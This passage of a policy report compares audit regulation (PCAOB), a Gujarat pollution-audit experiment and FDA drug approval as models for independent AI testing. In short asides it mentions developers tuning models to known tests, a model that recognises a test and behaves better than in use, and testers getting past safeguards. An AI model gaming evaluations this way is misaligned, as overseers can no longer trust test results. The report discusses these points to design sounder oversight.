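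This is good evidence that investors trusted audited accounts more once a regulator with real powers inspected the auditors. But the comparison is with the weak system that preceded the PCAOB, and Gipper and colleagues accept that thoroughly reformed peer review might have done as well. They did not count the costs of the new system. Two of the three researchers had ties to the board, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser, although the board did not fund the study. They measured what investors believed, so they would have found the same result if audits had only seemed to improve.

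Daniel Aobdia studied individual audits using confidential data he had access to as a research fellow at the PCAOB, including which audits it had inspected and how many hours the largest firms had spent on them. In *The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process* (2018), he found that inspections had opposite effects depending on the result.

When inspectors found a deficiency, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the following year than on clients whose audits weren't inspected, and its partners spent 20% more. Two years later, the client had to correct its published accounts less often. Other audits by the same partner or office also got more hours. But Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that when an audit passed, as 72% of inspected audits did, its quality fell the next year and its hours fell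 the year after that.

Aobdia suggested that auditors relax after a clean inspection because the board is less likely to inspect the same audit again soon, and because passing may tell them they did more work than they needed to. He proposed making inspections less predictable, but still thought they did more good than harm. The board inspected only about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits at each of the largest firms every year, so few audits could suffer from a clean result. The harm might not be so limited in AI, where an evaluator may test nearly every important model and a developer that passes comfortably could conclude that it can spend less on safety next time.

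Inspections also cost money. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's internal control audits, the firm's audit fees rose and it gave more of its clients a bad report on their controls. Many of those clients deserved the bad report, since their accounts contained errors.

The audit industry has long argued that inspectors fuss over paperwork. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, counted 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022 in an article published by NACD, an association of company directors. Inspectors judged 31% of them deficient, but fewer than 1% led to a major correction of the accounts. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that every deficient audit means false accounts. But it doesn't show that the deficiencies were trivial, because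 an auditor who skips checks can still be right if the client was honest. It is also hard to see why partners would put in 20% more hours to tidy up paperwork.

### The KPMG leak

The PCAOB has had its own scandal. In 2015 KPMG was doing worse in inspections than the other large firms, and it hired Brian Sweet, an official from the board. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was looking for a job at KPMG, leaked more lists. Senior partners had staff go back over some of the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. The leaks came to light in 2017, after a partner reported a tip she had received about her own audit. Prosecutors charged six people, and in 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because its auditors had also cheated on training exams.

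KPMG's inspection results could improve this way while the rest of its audits stayed the same. Something similar happens without a leak when auditors can guess which audits an inspector will choose. Large audit firms also inspect their own work, often predictably, and Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that end up being inspected. An AI developer that knows which tests an evaluator will run can likewise concentrate on improving its model's results on those tests. Keeping the tests secret is difficult for much the same reason that secrecy was difficult in auditing, which is that developers most want to hire the people who understand the tests.

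### Under new management

Political control over the PCAOB comes through the SEC, which has been able to dismiss board members at will since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2017 and removed the chair in 2021, each time after a new president took office.

In 2025 House Republicans voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, as part of President Trump's large tax and spending bill. A large group of accounting professors objected in *Concerns Regarding Section 50002 of the Committee Print to Eliminate the PCAOB* (2025), citing the research on inspections and arguing that the plan was rushed. Coates, Coffee and colleagues also opposed it in *Shadow SEC* (2025), but conceded that some people found the board too secretive and too focused on small firms. The Senate took the provision out.

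The board survived, but the SEC then changed its membership without any new law. Its chair, Erica Williams, was gone by the end of July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that she was forced out. The SEC then invited applications for all five seats before they were vacant. The head of the main accountants' association called this a clear signal to the remaining members, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Only one of them kept a seat. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at Ernst & Young.

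The board also cut its 2026 budget by 9%, to $362.1 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). If the SEC agrees, the 2027 budget will be $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026), about an eighth less than in 2025. The chair's pay fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%. SEC chair Paul Atkins, who had complained about the salaries as far back as 2007, defended the lower pay as closer to the ethos of public service (quoted in Jenkins, 2026).

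The board took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and had completed most of them before Williams left. Fines fell by half to $17.6 million, but JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* notes that 2024 was an unusual year and that the 2025 total was still above the average for 2020 to 2024.

In 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms bring in an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it still pursues enforcement. In November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further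 enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*), and under its new strategy they are to focus on conduct that costs investors money.

Some of this may be sensible. Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator* reports that Christina Ho, the former member, thinks the old approach frightened auditors and rewarded following procedure over doing good audits. She wants fewer inspections of individual audits at firms with good quality controls, and wants the SEC to take over enforcement.

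Outsiders can no longer tell what a good inspection result means. In August 2026 the PCAOB published its findings on the Big Four, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, asked whether auditors had improved or the regulator had become more lenient. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, he calculated that chance was very unlikely to explain the drop. He also noted that the board dated all four reports the same day in 2025, while in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. A firm can contest a draft finding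 with the board and then ask the SEC to review the final report before publication. Kramer suspects some firms did so successfully.

Kramer calls this speculation, and there are more ordinary possible explanations. The firms had already been improving for two years. The board also picks many audits for their risk, so a change in how it picks them could lower the rate even if the audits and inspections stayed the same. The year before, the board had published a staff study of the improvement along with the results, but this time it offered no explanation. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the drafts and the challenges confidential. That secrecy encourages firms to fix their faults, but if Kramer is wrong, it also makes it hard for the board to show that nobody pressured it.

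Audit firms are free to show their drafts to the independent directors of the companies they audit. Kramer suggests those directors ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and why. He thinks Congress could probably get the answers too, by holding public hearings.

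## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays

The reforms that followed Enron still let American companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement for pollution audits. In 2009 a team of economists and the state's environmental regulator ran an experiment that replaced it at about half the plants involved. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors lied far less once the plants no longer hired them, and that the dirtiest plants then cut their pollution.

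The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. It can order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, and it does use these powers. About a tenth of the plants in the experiment had lost a utility connection in the year before. But the board had few pollution readings it could trust.

### The old system

In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's own inspections weren't working and ordered the more polluting plants to get a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors had to visit in three different seasons, measure the pollution and send their report to both the plant and the board. The scheme had plenty of safeguards on paper: audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the board could ban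 auditors who filed false reports.

Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The board thought the reports were worthless and barely looked at them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board never acted on the results. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to use the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

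### What changed, and what happened

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
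- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and tested for the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

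Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. This let the researchers see how inaccurate auditors' reports were under each system.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings were far from the colleges'. The legal limit for dust and smoke particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors probably made up readings that were legal but not clean enough to attract attention. If plants had been running their equipment just well enough to stay legal, the colleges' readings would have clustered just under the limit too.

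Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants in the band just under the dust limit, where the colleges found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors. The same auditors were more or less honest depending on who had hired them, whereas Americans who tell pollsters they want independent experts to test AI may be thinking about who the experts are.

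About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants did nearly all the cleaning up. This fits how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Truthful reports therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to clean up.

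The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system raise the estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They had reason to think those readings were real, because the plants had histories of violations. They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

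### Which part did the work?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and had too few plants to test each alone. A small example shows why that matters. An auditor who cares only about money will tell the truth if

G < r × P

where G is the gain from a false clean report, r is the chance that a re-check exposes it, and P is the penalty. Suppose that a clean report lets the auditor skip measurements that would cost 20,000 rupees, and that under the old system it also keeps a client worth 40,000. Suppose the penalty is 200,000 rupees in lost future business. (All these numbers are invented.)

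| System | G | r | r × P | Auditor's cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60,000 | 2% | 4,000 | lie |
| Random assignment and central pay only | 20,000 | 2% | 4,000 | lie |
| Re-checks only | 60,000 | 20% | 40,000 | lie |
| All of these | 20,000 | 20% | 40,000 | tell the truth |

Here the two reforms work only in combination. They also make bribery more expensive, because the plant now has to offer more than 20,000 rupees to make lying worthwhile. But with a penalty of 400,000 rupees, re-checks alone would be enough, and plants could go on choosing their own auditors. We can't tell from the experiment which of these cases applied in Gujarat.

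Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, and nothing similar happened under the old system. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed then. Re-checks probably mattered too. When the colleges began re-measuring plants under the old system, auditors whose work they had recently checked became more accurate at those plants. Higher pay by itself probably did little, since without re-checks an auditor could take the extra money without reporting more accurately.

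### Who chooses the targets

While the audit experiment was running, the researchers ran a separate experiment on the board's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. The inspectors issued more citations for violations, but the plants complied only slightly more often and average pollution barely fell.

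The likely reason is that the board was already choosing its targets well. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Random visits went to many plants with minor violations, which the board rarely punished hard, and to fewer extreme polluters. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections of plants the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

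This is a good argument for letting inspectors decide where to look, but in the model, the board aims to cut as much pollution as possible. A captured body could use the same freedom to avoid inspecting companies it favors, and one under political pressure could use it to target a company the government dislikes.

The two experiments are compatible because an oversight body can choose whom to inspect while a lottery chooses the auditor. Some random re-checks can keep those it doesn't choose from feeling safe. The board's freedom was also less useful than it could have been because it had poor information about pollution, which honest audits would improve.

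### From experiment to law

Gujarat adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of development evaluations that helped pay for this one, reports that in 2012 the board's leaders approved random allocation of auditors, a set fee and re-checks by academic experts. They put the changes into effect in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, also credits the experiment with the reform.

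The Indian blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones the client picks. He called the old system a straw man and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. But he also thought the study had helped to overcome resistance inside the board. That may have been its main use, because the board had gone without the remedy since 1996, even if it was obvious.

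Random assignment has since become national law in India. Rule 13 of the environmental audit rules issued in August 2025 requires a random method for assigning registered auditors to projects (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). By June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, was presenting third-party audits as a way to fight illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

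The national rules are vaguer about the rest of the package. They leave audit fees to later guidelines. They require a designated agency to monitor auditors' performance, but that clause doesn't set a rate of re-checks. Another clause lets auditors take on work assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. In the example above, random assignment didn't make auditors honest when re-checks were rare, so the rules' effect depends a good deal on the guidelines.

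The rules may also do little for public trust. Auditors have to keep what they learn about a project confidential, and if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report is final. This guards against corrupt auditors, but it also lets a government overrule honest ones. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in who has authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

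### Could the same reforms work for AI?

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because auditors and colleges used the same instruments and standard procedures, so repeated large gaps between their readings cast doubt on the auditor. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are seldom this standardized. The result depends on how well the testers prompt the model, which tools they give it and how long they keep trying. If one team finds that a model can't help build a weapon and another gets useful help from it, the first team may have lied, cut corners or just been less skilled.

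A finding that a model is dangerous is much easier to check than a finding that it is safe, which is the result a developer would like to buy. A tester who has found a way past a model's safeguards can hand over the prompt, and someone else can try it within minutes. People may still disagree about how much the finding matters, as they did over Anthropic's Fable 5.

In the example, suppose a re-check exposes a false clean report only 40% of the time. If 20% of audits are re-checked, r falls to 8% and the expected penalty to 16,000 rupees, less than the 20,000 the auditor saves by skipping the work. The oversight body could bring the expected penalty back to 40,000 by re-checking half of all audits, but it would need more experts, who are already scarce. It could raise the penalty instead, but that would also punish honest auditors more harshly for missing something difficult.

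AI audits are easier to recheck than pollution audits, because smoke disperses but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested. The oversight body can use that copy to check whether the auditor ran the reported tests and whether the developer released the same model. This would catch the crudest fraud in Gujarat, where some auditors seem to have reported measurements they never took. Even with these checks, an AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, just as Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls for the day.

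Random assignment and central payment don't depend on an agreed instrument, so they should be easier to copy. But they need enough auditors to make a lottery worthwhile. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations may be able to test the largest AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in complex settings like financial auditing, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would make sense for AI too.

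The central pool also has to pay auditors enough to test thoroughly. In Gujarat, the researchers set the fee using the board's list of charges for taking and analysing samples. AI testing has no standard price, and a thorough search for dangerous capabilities can always go on longer. If the fee is too low, AI auditors will have the same reason to skimp as Gujarat's auditors had under the old system, even though the developer no longer hires them.

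## The US Food and Drug Administration: the power to keep a product off the market

Drug companies need pre-market approval in the United States. They may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, agrees that it is safe and that it works, and they have to supply the evidence. In Gujarat, by contrast, factories kept running while auditors measured their pollution, and the regulator had to find a violation before it could punish a factory. Pre-market approval puts the FDA at the top of the ladder of powers. Yet in September 2024, 73% of Americans were confident that the agency gave trustworthy information about public health, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The FDA has held this power for decades, so enforcement power does not always destroy trust in an oversight body.

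### The burden of proof

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to try it on people. The first human trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and aim to find a safe dose. Trials on a few hundred patients follow, then larger ones that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA doctors and statisticians reanalyse the results, and inspectors may visit the trial sites and the factory. If the evidence falls short, the FDA sends the company a letter explaining why, and the company can resubmit its application.

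The burden of proof gives drug companies a reason to disclose information, because they can't sell a product without it. A developer that may sell its product until someone finds a fault has a reason to withhold information. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the FDA is effective because it controls which products reach the market. Fines are a weaker threat, it argues, because the biggest technology companies can treat them as one more expense.

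Companies can still lie about what they found. In 1960 the FDA approved MER/29, a cholesterol drug from Richardson-Merrell, based on animal tests that the company had falsified. The drug gave some patients cataracts, and in 1964 the company pleaded no contest to criminal charges. Today the FDA can also ban individuals from the industry for falsifying records. This penalty targets people who may not be deterred by the risk to their firm's reputation, people like the partner who ran the Enron audit.

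### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under a law Congress passed in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling.

The thalidomide application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. She thought the evidence of safety was weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. The company complained to her superiors. In early 1961 she read a report of nerve damage in British patients and began to ask what the drug might do to a fetus. That November, after a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies with missing or malformed limbs, its German maker withdrew it. The drug had harmed around 10,000 children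 worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that Richardson-Merrell gave to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research.

After the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress unanimously passed a drug bill that had been struggling. The law required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object. The law also tightened control over experiments on people, which closed the route by which thalidomide had reached American patients.

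Kelsey first refused the drug because the company had not proved it was safe. She did not yet know about the birth defects, so the burden of proof protected people from a danger that nobody had identified. The case was also unusually lucky for the agency's reputation, because Americans could see in Germany the harm she had spared them.

### Whom the agency has to please

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a long history of the FDA, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also a limit on it. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, he traces both the major drug laws and the FDA's reputation to a few "policy tragedies" like thalidomide.

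On this theory, an agency has several audiences: Congress, the courts, its political superiors, the companies it regulates, scientists, patients and the press. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that they judge the agency on its results, expertise, procedures and morals. A good reputation gives an agency power. Companies run a trial when an FDA reviewer suggests it, without waiting for an order, and a politician who overrules a trusted agency risks the blame for the next disaster. Politicians may also hesitate to ask such an agency hard questions, so a reputation that protects an agency can also make it less accountable.

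The FDA's audiences often want different things. In 2008 the agency provisionally approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer. Later trials found serious side effects and no sign that the drug lengthened these patients' lives, and in 2011 the FDA withdrew its approval for that use, although women who believed Avastin was keeping them alive had pleaded with the agency not to. The decision helped the FDA's standing with scientists, who wanted it to act on the trials it had asked for, and hurt its standing with many patients. Keeping the approval would have had the opposite effect, and companies would have learned that they could ignore the results of follow-up trials.

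The theory's weakness is that almost any decision can seem to confirm it afterwards, because an agency can protect its reputation either by approving a drug or by refusing it. The theory is more useful for predicting which audience an agency will listen to, and Carpenter's work on approval times tests such predictions.

### Fees and deadlines

In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, demanding faster access to new drugs. Four years later Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application. The money paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and by 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

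The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from the companies the FDA regulates pay for 65% of its work. That figure fits the drug programme better than the whole agency, where the share is nearer half. Both shares are large, but the arrangement is safer than Arthur Andersen's, because a company owes the fee whether or not it gets its approval and can't take its business to a more lenient regulator. Pressure on the FDA comes every five years, when it negotiates with the industry over the fees and what it will deliver in return.

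Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether deadlines made reviewers careless. In March 2008 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to turn out dangerous. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA could not reproduce their numbers, and one of its officials pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway.

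Carpenter conceded that the FDA had found real mistakes but said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He corrected the data and kept his conclusion. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the new figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15% later left the market or received a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs.

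These percentages come to about 13 and 11 drugs. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but a few wrong dates could shrink it. Moving four of the dangerous drugs from the first group to the second would narrow it to about 11% against 7%. The two sides also seem to have sorted the drugs differently, because 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) again concluded that deadlines had bunched approvals together and probably made the last-minute ones less safe. The finding is plausible and has survived one serious challenge, but another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more trouble later.

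### Aduhelm

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's reviewers in public and often vote, but the agency makes the final decision. The committees are a form of institutionalised distrust, because anyone can compare the experts' advice with the agency's decision.

In November 2020 one of these committees considered Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed certain to fail. It then reanalysed the data and found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly. The committee's main question was whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

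The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 on different grounds, reasoning that the drug was likely to help patients because it clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned. One of them, the Harvard doctor Aaron Kesselheim, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up Aduhelm, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

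Patient groups had lobbied hard for approval, so the agency's decision pleased them but alienated another audience. The agency also changed the question after losing the advisers' vote, which did more damage than the disagreement itself. The FDA had overruled its advisers about once a year from 2010 to 2021 without much fuss, according to research described in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. Medicare's refusal also shows that an approved product can still fail if an important buyer no longer trusts the regulator.

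### The agency in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025, which gave him authority over the FDA. The president can fire the agency's commissioner at will. Marty Makary, President Trump's first choice, resigned in May 2026 after scientific disputes, firings and leaks. A lawyer friendly with the president's son ran the agency until 30 November, when Kennedy named Sara Brenner, one of his own advisers, as acting head. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) reports that Trump had withdrawn his nominee for the permanent job two weeks earlier. According to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026), some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

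The FDA's drug centre had five directors in 2025. One of them, Richard Pazdur, left after less than a month in the post and 26 years at the agency, believing that politics was no longer kept separate from its science. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after the previous year's layoffs and departures.

Political officials used the FDA's approval power both to delay products and to speed them up. In April 2025 Brenner told vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine, which the FDA approved a month later with new restrictions. ABC News reports that she also helped run a programme that sped up approval of drugs the administration favoured.

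The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Three agency officials told her that the White House now had to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to handle. In March 2026, the administration arranged a private press call about a disputed treatment for Huntington's disease instead of calling a committee meeting. On the call, a senior FDA official, speaking anonymously, attacked the treatment, called the committees slow and costly, and said their members did not do their homework.

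The decline began long before Trump's return. About half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, but only 6% did in 2021, AJMC reports. Worries about members' interests also have some basis. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study that found frequent ties between patient and consumer representatives and groups funded by drug companies. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the FDA has failed for more than 13 years to issue legally required guidance on how it judges conflicts of interest. But across the 17 opioid meetings covered in the GAO report, with about 29 members invited to each, the agency had to exclude members only 15 times, or from about 3% of the places. This suggests that better rules could handle the problem.

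When the committees did meet, the agency followed their advice less often. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. (Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025, while Lawrence counted 14.) Seven cases are too few to prove much, since even at the old rate, three or more disagreements would occur about one time in eleven.

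An agency can also get the advice it wants by choosing its advisers. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs that Kennedy's followers like, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. The panel included people who promoted such products, as *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) had reported beforehand.

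### What happened to public trust

In the Annenberg survey of August 2026, 59% of respondents were confident in the FDA's information, down from 73% two years earlier. The share who were very confident fell from 23% to 11%. Nearly all of the decline came in 2025. People's confidence in their own doctors hardly changed, so the fall was not part of a general loss of faith in medicine.

Other polls suggest the decline began earlier. KFF, a health research organisation, published its *Poll* as Trump's second term began. *Poll* found that 53% trusted the FDA to make the right health recommendations, down from 65% in June 2023. KFF asked about recommendations and Annenberg asked about information, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

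Trust in the FDA depended heavily on party. Democrats' confidence in the FDA and two other health agencies fell from 87–94% in September 2024 to 65–70% in August 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). KFF found that Republicans' trust in the FDA's vaccine information rose by about 10 points from 2023 to 2025. Much of the agency's apparent diffuse support was probably approval of whoever was running it.

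However, in April 2026 no more than four in ten Republicans or Democrats were confident that the FDA could act without outside interference, according to KFF (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of people had confidence in career scientists at the health agencies, while 43% had confidence in those agencies' leaders.

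None of these polls asked specifically about drug approvals. But the FDA had the same power over drugs in 2026 as in 2024, so that power can't explain the fall in trust. A change in who controlled it is a much better explanation.

### Is the agency too slow?

Economists have long made the opposite complaint, that fear of blame makes the FDA too reluctant to approve drugs. An official who approves a deadly drug may have to explain the decision to Congress. Delaying a good drug also leads to deaths, but the families rarely know that a treatment was awaiting approval.

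Suppose a drug will save S lives if it is good and cost L lives if it is bad, and q is the chance that it is bad. An agency that counts every life equally approves it if

(1 − q) × S > q × L

If S and L are both 1,000, it approves any drug with less than a 50% chance of being bad. Now suppose officials care ten times as much about deaths that people can blame on them. They multiply the right-hand side by 10, and the limit drops to about 9%. They would refuse a drug with a 20% chance of being bad, although on average it would save 800 lives and cost 200. (The numbers are invented.)

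Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, found in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and he saw little sign that the remaining drugs were better. Others replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. The fee law offers a clearer test because it sped up reviews without lowering the formal standard of evidence. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had led to the loss of at most 56,000. By those estimates, the deadlines were worth having even if Carpenter is right about their dangers.

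The agency is faster than it was. A 2012 comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that it took a median of 303 days to finish its first review of a new drug, compared with 366 for its European counterpart. Blame can also push it towards approval. Carpenter found in 2002 that drugs were approved faster when the disease had a rich patient organisation or a lot of press coverage. Aduhelm had both. So fear of blame probably makes the FDA uneven more than slow, with patients who can make themselves heard getting faster and sometimes worse decisions.

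### An FDA for AI models

Several authors have proposed similar approval for the most capable AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering it, but lists preparations that governments should make first. Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought that simply copying drug approval would work badly for AI, partly because it is hard to say what the product is and partly because nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms.

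Requiring approval before release would have been better than the June halt of Anthropic's Fable 5. The dispute would have happened before anyone depended on the model, and Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards worked.

But a burden of proof works only if people agree on what counts as proof. The 1962 law could demand well-controlled investigations because doctors already knew how to run them. AI testing has no equally settled method, so officials could refuse or approve any model, and a developer would have no standard to hold them to. A ten-month review would also take longer than many models stay at the frontier, and developers keep changing models after release, whereas a pill stays the same.

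A check before sale might also come too late. A drug in a warehouse is harmless, but a thief can copy a dangerous AI model, or its developer can use it inside the company without selling it. Richardson-Merrell used "research" tablets to get round the 1938 law in much the same way. An AI law would therefore need to cover large-scale internal use as well as sales. The AI Now Institute adds that, since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Congress would have to spell out such powers in advance, and the technology may have changed by the time the agency uses them.

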